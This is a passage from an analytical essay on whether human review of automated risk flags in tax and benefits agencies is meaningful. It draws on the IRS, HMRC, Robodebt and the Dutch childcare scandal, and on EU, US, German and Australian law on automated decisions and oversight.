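In the first year, 20 new employees add only 56 audits. Over the first two years, the agency completes 1,041 fewer audits than it would have with its original staff, although it employs 60 people throughout.

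More intensive training reduces the number of audits completed in the first year. If ten experienced auditors did nothing but train the recruits, the agency would have 51,000 hours left and complete 775 audits, fewer than if it had hired nobody. But if this made the recruits fully productive in their second year, the agency would complete 2,525 audits over the two years, compared with 2,459 under the lighter programme. Intensive training can be worthwhile, but a manager judged on this year's audits has good reason to avoid it.

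The calculation assumes that all the recruits stay and that the agency still has good trainers. But the IRS has fewer experienced people to train them, because so many older employees have left.

The assessment deadline makes late hiring even less useful. Under its usual rules, the IRS has about two years after a return is filed to open an audit. Recruits who start on the day a return arrives will not be fully productive until that time has run out. An agency that starts hiring after a backlog appears will therefore run out of time to audit many of the cases in it. It needs to hire for the flags it expects two or three years ahead.

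A model can help recruits by finding suitable cases for them, as the IRS's Line Anomaly Recommender does. But it can also take away the simpler work they would learn from. When the IRS automated the classification of individual returns, examiners no longer got practice scanning a wide range of returns. The IRS could still ask recruits to classify a few hundred returns by hand and compare their choices with the model's and with the audit results.

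### Scaling up checks quickly at HMRC

Some agencies increase their checks before their staff have become experts. From 2022, HMRC sharply increased its checks on claims for research-and-development tax relief, which is for companies whose projects try to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty. It had good reason to do so, as error and fraud made up an estimated 16.7 per cent of the relief for 2020–21, or about £1.13 billion, based on its random checks.

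HMRC gave much of this work to teams that handled large numbers of claims by letter, often with less experienced staff. The Chartered Institute of Taxation and other advisers complained that officers sent standard letters, did not engage with technical explanations and refused valid claims. Advisers whose clients lost money are not neutral, but their complaint is plausible because a general tax officer can't easily tell whether a software project solved a real technological problem or only applied a known method. These checks are not known to come from AI flags, but they are an example of an agency expanding review faster than it could train specialists.

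An invented example shows why such an approach can look successful from inside the agency. Suppose an agency checks 1,000 claims, of which 250 are invalid. Experienced officers take 20 hours per claim and get 5 per cent wrong, while new officers take eight hours and get 20 per cent wrong. When the agency refuses a valid claim, the company disputes the decision half the time, and each dispute takes 40 hours of staff time.

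| | Experienced officers | New officers |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on checks | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Valid claims refused | 38 | 150 |
| Invalid claims accepted | 13 | 50 |
| Hours spent on disputes | 760 | 3,000 |
| Total hours | 20,760 | 11,000 |

The new officers need about half the hours, even counting the time spent on disputes. But they refuse about four times as many valid claims, and 75 of the companies they wrongly refuse give up without a dispute. At £50,000 a claim, the agency would record £3.75 million in savings from companies that owed nothing. The worse checks would look better on both staff hours and yield.

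The agency could keep much of the speed by dividing the work between new officers and specialists. New officers can check that the costs match the payroll, the dates are right and the company has answered every question. They could then pass claims with a real scientific dispute to someone who knows the field. If 300 of the 1,000 claims each needed four hours from a specialist, that would take 1,200 hours. The specialist reviews could save time overall if they prevented 30 disputes, and they would spare many of the companies that now give up.

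## When does human review become a formality?

The new officers in that example make many mistakes, but their decisions change what happens to a claim. Review becomes a formality when cases would end the same way without the reviewer. An agency can reach this point without changing its procedures. The Tax Adviser uses the term "control dilution" for the risk that oversight weakens when AI increases the volume and speed of the work but the review process stays the same.

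### What an agency can measure

An agency can record how long a reviewer spends on a case, which evidence she opens, how often she rejects a flag and what burdens she faces when she does, although nobody can see how hard she thinks.

An average review time can hide cases that were barely read. If a reviewer decides ten cases in two hours, she may have spent 12 minutes on each, or three minutes on nine of them and 93 on the tenth. A better measure is the share of decisions made in less time than anyone would need to read the file. Even this can overstate how much checking is done, because staff may leave a file open while they do something else.

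Access to evidence means the reviewer can see and understand the records behind a flag. At the Australian Taxation Office, a person formally oversees decisions that go against a taxpayer. But *Balancing innovation and integrity* (Guglyuvatyy, 2025) reports that the office has acknowledged its staff are becoming less able to explain what its AI produces. The office had 43 AI models in production in May 2024, and national auditors found that 74 per cent of its production models lacked a completed data ethics assessment.

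A reviewer's freedom to disagree with a flag is harder to measure, but there are signs of it. She has little freedom if a manager must countersign every flag she rejects but none that she accepts, or if her office has a target for money recovered. An agency could also check whether it criticised the ten reviewers who rejected the most flags last year or used their reasons to fix the model.

### Why a low rejection rate proves nothing by itself

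Reviewers may reject few flags because they are careless or because the flags are good. In the French list on rental relief, 93 per cent of the flags were right, so if staff had rejected a third of them, most of those rejections would have been wrong.

The rejection rate mixes three unknowns:

R = (1 − p)·b + p·g

Here R is the share of all flags that reviewers reject, p is the share of flags that are sound, b is the share of unsound flags that reviewers reject, and g is the share of sound flags that they reject by mistake. Many combinations give the same R. Suppose three offices each receive 1,000 flags and reject 30:

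| | Sound flags | Unsound flags | Sound flags rejected | Unsound flags rejected | Unsound flags accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 970 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Office B | 600 | 400 | 0 | 30 | 370 |
| Office C | 600 | 400 | 18 | 12 | 388 |

A rejection rate alone doesn't show how well an office reviews flagged cases. Suppose three offices each report a rejection rate of 3 per cent. Office A could be reviewing perfectly, Office B could be catching only the most obvious errors, and Office C's rejections could be no better than random.

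Rechecking a sample of cases would tell the offices apart. If other reviewers rechecked 200 accepted flags from each office without knowing the first decision, they should find no unsound flags in Office A, about 76 in Office B and about 80 in Office C. Rechecking each office's 30 rejected flags would separate B from C, because 18 of C's rejections were mistakes. At an hour per flag, this would take 230 hours for each office. An agency with 20,000 flags would not need a much larger sample, because precision depends mainly on how many cases it rechecks.

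A high rejection rate is no better evidence. Staff may reject flags because the model is poor, because they distrust it, or because each flag they accept gives them an audit to do.

### Robodebt: from 20,000 checks a year to 20,000 letters a week

The Australian scheme commonly known as Robodebt was set up to recover overpaid benefits. It began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran under several names until late 2019, according to Services Australia, which now pays benefits. That agency's predecessor, the Department of Human Services, had long compared the earnings people declared while on benefits with what their employers reported to the tax office.

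The comparison produced about 300,000 mismatches a year. Staff investigated roughly 20,000 of the highest-risk ones and left the rest because manual checks cost too much, according to *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman (Glenn, 2017). A compliance officer would read the file, contact the person and, if the mismatch remained, require the employer to provide detailed pay records.

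For 2016–17 the department planned about 783,000 reviews, 39 times as many as before. If each manual check had taken an officer five hours, the same total staff time would have allowed less than eight minutes per case. The department avoided this problem by removing officers from most cases. A computer sent the letters, and the recipients had to explain the mismatch online.

After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, which equalled the number of files its officers had reviewed in a year. This figure comes from the Royal Commission's final report on the scheme, quoted at length in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The department carried out another 681,292 reviews under a later version of the scheme from early 2017, according to the Australian Government's response to the Commission.

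If a person did not reply, or accepted the employer's figure, the system spread the earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no earnings. The system would divide her $13,000 over 26 fortnights and treat her as having failed to declare $500 in each fortnight on benefits. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, it would claim back $200 for each of those 13 fortnights, or $2,600. The department could then add a 10 per cent fee.

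By 27 January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the online system had debts that relied on averaging, 99,404 in all. Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, and lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging.

Many people never had a real chance to object. Only about 40 per cent of people in the 2015 pilots contacted the department, and some letters went to addresses that were years out of date. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online. It also expected them to produce payslips from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

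### What did the harm in Australia?

A shortage of reviewers gave the department a reason to automate, but it does not explain the false debts. Between July 2015 and the start of the online system a year later, staff handled 100,000 mismatches by hand, using the same approach the computer later applied. If a person did not respond, the department relied on the tax office figure to raise a debt. More reviewers following that rule would have produced more false debts.

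An unlawful rule and the policy decision to apply it to hundreds of thousands of people caused most of the harm. Removing the officers made it worse, because they would have asked the student's employer when she worked. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Royal Commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. The commission also found that debts went out on incorrect or misapplied data "with no review", according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*.

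The expected savings also rested on the department's mistaken assumption that the hundreds of thousands of unchecked mismatches concealed large debts. A mismatch did not always mean an overpayment, and the Commission thought that the 20,000 files officers had already checked each year had probably yielded most of the money. The invented agency faces the same problem with poor flags when it lowers its threshold.

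The Ombudsman's investigation shows how an outside review can also become a formality. Glenn reported that about 20 per cent of cases led to no debt after the person made contact, the same share as under the manual process, and he disagreed with calling this an error rate. The match was less reassuring than it seemed, because officers had previously picked the riskiest files and the share with no debt should have risen once the department included weaker ones. The figure also left out people who owed something but were billed too much.

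Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had, but he did not have all the evidence he needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and that another had intentionally misled a partner department in 2015 while the Cabinet submission was being prepared. The scheme resumed after the Ombudsman's report and continued until the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process broke the law. The government later cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and repaid the money.

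### A score without reasons in the Netherlands

Robodebt took people out of most decisions, but the Dutch tax authority kept them involved, at least for the applications that its model flagged. Its benefits office, Toeslagen, paid parents part of their childcare costs in advance and worked out the final amount later. From 2013 it used a risk classification model to score applications for errors and possible fraud, and it sent those with the highest scores to civil servants for investigation.

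Reviewers of flagged Dutch childcare benefit applications were not told why a score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Amnesty campaigns against such systems, but official reports support much of its account. The Dutch data protection authority's investigation, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020), found that the model used applicants' nationality as an indicator, which the authority ruled unlawful and discriminatory. A reviewer who saw only a high score could not know that nationality had helped to raise it.

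The regulator also waited a long time for an accurate answer. In 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. Almost two years later, the director of Toeslagen admitted that the earlier statements had been wrong or incomplete.

As soon as the model selected an application, Toeslagen suspended the payments. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) describes how staff then asked parents for more evidence but often refused to tell them what was missing. Staff could label someone a fraudster however small the error, and a missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the authority to reclaim all the benefits it had paid.

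That rule made the model look accurate. A reviewer who searches years of contracts and payments for errors will often find one. If she finds a missing signature, the authority records the flag as justified and the parents owe thousands of euros. She might spend an hour on every case and read every document. Her time per case would then suggest careful review, and only an outsider who questioned the rule would notice the problem.

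Reviewers also had a reason to accept flags. The tax authority had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover its own cost. Amnesty calls this a perverse incentive to seize as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were true.

Policy and harsh rules therefore caused most of the harm in the Netherlands, and reviewers who weren't told why a case was flagged were poorly placed to limit it. Scarce staff time played a smaller part, most clearly in how the authority handled requests to repay in instalments. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused an instalment plan. According to Amnesty, it used this threshold only to speed up decisions on thousands of requests. More staff could have checked those cases individually, but they would still have had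 to apply the rule on missing signatures.

People could also be drawn into the scandal without being selected by the model. A separate team looked for organised fraud, and the regulator found that Toeslagen had unlawfully used nationality in that work too. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, but it is unclear from that number how many of them the model had selected.

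### When does European law treat a score as a decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under one exception, a country can pass a law that allows such decisions and protects people's rights, and the regulation's preamble mentions monitoring tax evasion as a possible purpose. Article 22 protects only individuals, so a company cannot rely on it when a model flags its VAT return.

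An agency can't avoid the article's requirements by adding a reviewer who always agrees with the system. In guidelines finalized in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. These criteria are similar to the measures above, but the guidelines don't specify how many minutes a review should take or how many cases a reviewer can handle.

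The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the company that knows how the score works could say it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain the score.

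The UK government had used a similar argument about visas. Between 2015 and 2020, the Home Office sorted applications into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers scrutinised the riskier ones more closely. *When is a decision automated* describes how the Home Office maintained that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. The SCHUFA ruling weakened that argument in the EU, at least where officers rarely depart from the score.

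For tax agencies, how the ruling applies depends largely on what happens after a flag. If a high score leads almost automatically to a frozen payment, as in the Netherlands, the ruling gives the claimant a strong argument. If it leads only to an audit in which an examiner starts afresh, it is less clear that the score alone significantly affects the taxpayer. The measures of review would be useful evidence in a dispute, although a court would find a low rejection rate as hard to interpret as a manager does.

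Courts can also object to a system's secrecy. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch government system for identifying possible fraud. Guglyuvatyy reports that the court found a violation of the right to privacy, citing a lack of transparency in how the system generated risk profiles.

### Why most tax models escape the AI Act's strictest duties

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including many that law enforcement authorities use. But its preamble says that systems intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as law enforcement systems. A model that picks returns for ordinary audits will therefore usually not be classed as high-risk, but one that helps investigate tax crimes may be.

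The Act bans systems that use only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. According to its preamble, the ban does not cover tools that customs authorities use to predict where drugs or illicit goods are likely to be, for instance from known smuggling routes.

The high-risk list does include AI that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, or whether to reduce or reclaim those benefits. A new version of the Dutch model would probably be high-risk even if a tax authority ran it. The authority would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The system's design would have to help them stay aware of automation bias and let them override its output.

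These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as machinery.

### Human review and penalties in the US

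The IRS updated its AI governance policy in February 2026 to integrate guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Treasury, according to GAO. OMB's April 2025 memorandum to federal agencies sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. A system can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. For these systems, agencies must train staff to interpret the output and must provide human oversight that suits the use.

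It is less certain which audit models this covers. The IRS could argue that a score only suggests where to look and that any tax bill is based on the examiner's findings. For the model that suggests issues on individual returns, the examiner and manager can already drop a suggestion, but OMB does not say how long they must spend on it.

Congress passed a much older and more specific rule for penalties in 1998, partly to stop examiners from threatening penalties as a bargaining tool. Under section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code, the IRS can't assess a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who first determined it, or a designated higher official, approves it in writing. The Tax Court has generally accepted a signature as enough, without asking how carefully the supervisor read the file.

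The rule requiring a supervisor to approve penalties exempts some of them, including any "automatically calculated through electronic means". Suppose a computer finds that a taxpayer left out income and owes another $6,600. It adds a 20 per cent penalty of $1,320 for a substantial understatement and sends a notice. If the taxpayer does not respond, the IRS can assess the penalty without anyone approving it. If she challenges the penalty or the tax and an employee considers her reply before the IRS assesses the penalty, a supervisor must approve it.

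The exemption makes sense if the rule is meant to stop examiners from misusing their discretion, because automated decisions involve no bargaining. But it leaves a large gap in the rule as a safeguard against mistakes. Two officials review the case when someone understands the notice and answers it, but there may be no review for someone who has moved house and missed it. Robodebt was hardest on the same group.

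### Does any of these laws set a minimum?

None of these laws sets a minimum time per case or a minimum number of reviewers. An agency could double its flags, keep the same staff and still satisfy the wording of most of them. The AI Act comes closest to a rule about resources because it requires "necessary support" for people who oversee high-risk systems. A regulator might decide that this includes enough time to review each case.

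Germany's tax law is more concrete. Section 88(5) of its Fiscal Code allows tax offices to use automated risk management, but officials must examine the cases it marks for examination. They must also be able to pick other cases themselves, and the system has to send them a sufficient number of randomly chosen cases for a full examination. The law does not define "sufficient". But because officials must examine the marked cases, an office with too few staff has to mark fewer cases or fall behind.

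A fixed minimum review time would have its own problems. A reviewer would need far less than ten minutes to check an arithmetic error, but far more to review a partnership with several tiers. Staff might also leave the file open until the ten minutes were up. A law could instead require agencies to publish the hours they spend on review, the number of flags they review and the results of a blind recheck.

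The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in Australia, with a clear route for people to seek review and published business rules that independent experts can examine. It also recommended a body with power to audit such systems. These proposals address the secrecy that protected averaging, but like the European and American rules, they do not specify how many people an agency needs.

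### Can a duty of human oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argues that human review can become a formality. He first claims that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and they may override it when it is right. The experiments with Dutch civil servants suggest that automation bias is less severe, but they do not show that reviewers can reliably spot bad advice.

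Green's second claim follows from the first. If oversight does not work, requiring it makes a flawed system look safe. The agency can use an algorithm the public would otherwise reject, because a person is formally in charge. When something goes wrong, it can blame that person instead of the managers who bought the system. A Dutch reviewer who had to work with an unexplained score and a harsh rule fits this description well.

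Rather than let algorithms decide alone, Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before it puts the system into use. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. Amnesty International went further in June 2026, calling for a ban on risk profiling in social security fraud detection, migration and crime control, even when humans make the final decisions.

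The best reply to Green is that an agency can test whether its reviewers catch errors instead of assuming that oversight works or fails. Most of that test is the blind recheck of accepted and rejected flags. For the invented agency, rechecking 200 of each would take 400 hours, the same time as ten audits, and give a margin of error of at most about seven percentage points for each group.

Logged reasons show whether reviewers' decisions improve the system. Suppose reviewers reject 4,000 flags and record that in 1,200 of them the bank had already corrected its report. If the agency updates the bank records before the next run, it saves 1,200 hours of triage. If most acceptances carry the same pasted sentence, the agency has good reason to suspect that staff are not reading the files.

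Appeals add a judgement from outside the agency. If taxpayers win 120 of 300 appeals, the agency needs to find out whether the errors came from its examiners, its rules or its flags. The agency should also recheck some bills that nobody contested, as it should with automatic corrections.

Human review works only if someone acts on the results. Members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled against income averaging in individual cases from 2017, but the department neither appealed the rulings nor stopped using the method. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies set up a system to bring such rulings to senior officials' attention.

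Sampling can also miss errors in the rule itself. If the second reviewers apply the same unlawful rule as the first, they will confirm nearly every false debt. An agency therefore needs lawyers or outside experts to check whether the rule is right for at least part of the sample. This check would have had a good chance of catching averaging, since government lawyers had recognised the problem before the scheme began.

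This approach is compatible with Green's demand for evidence in advance. An agency could run a model on past cases, measure how many unsound flags its reviewers accept, and publish the result before launch. It could also commit to stop opening cases from the model if more than, say, a quarter of the accepted flags in a later sample turn out to be unsound. A body with no stake in the money recovered should decide whether to stop. Managers at the Dutch tax authority would have had a strong reason to continue, because they needed that money to justify the cost of their fraud detection.
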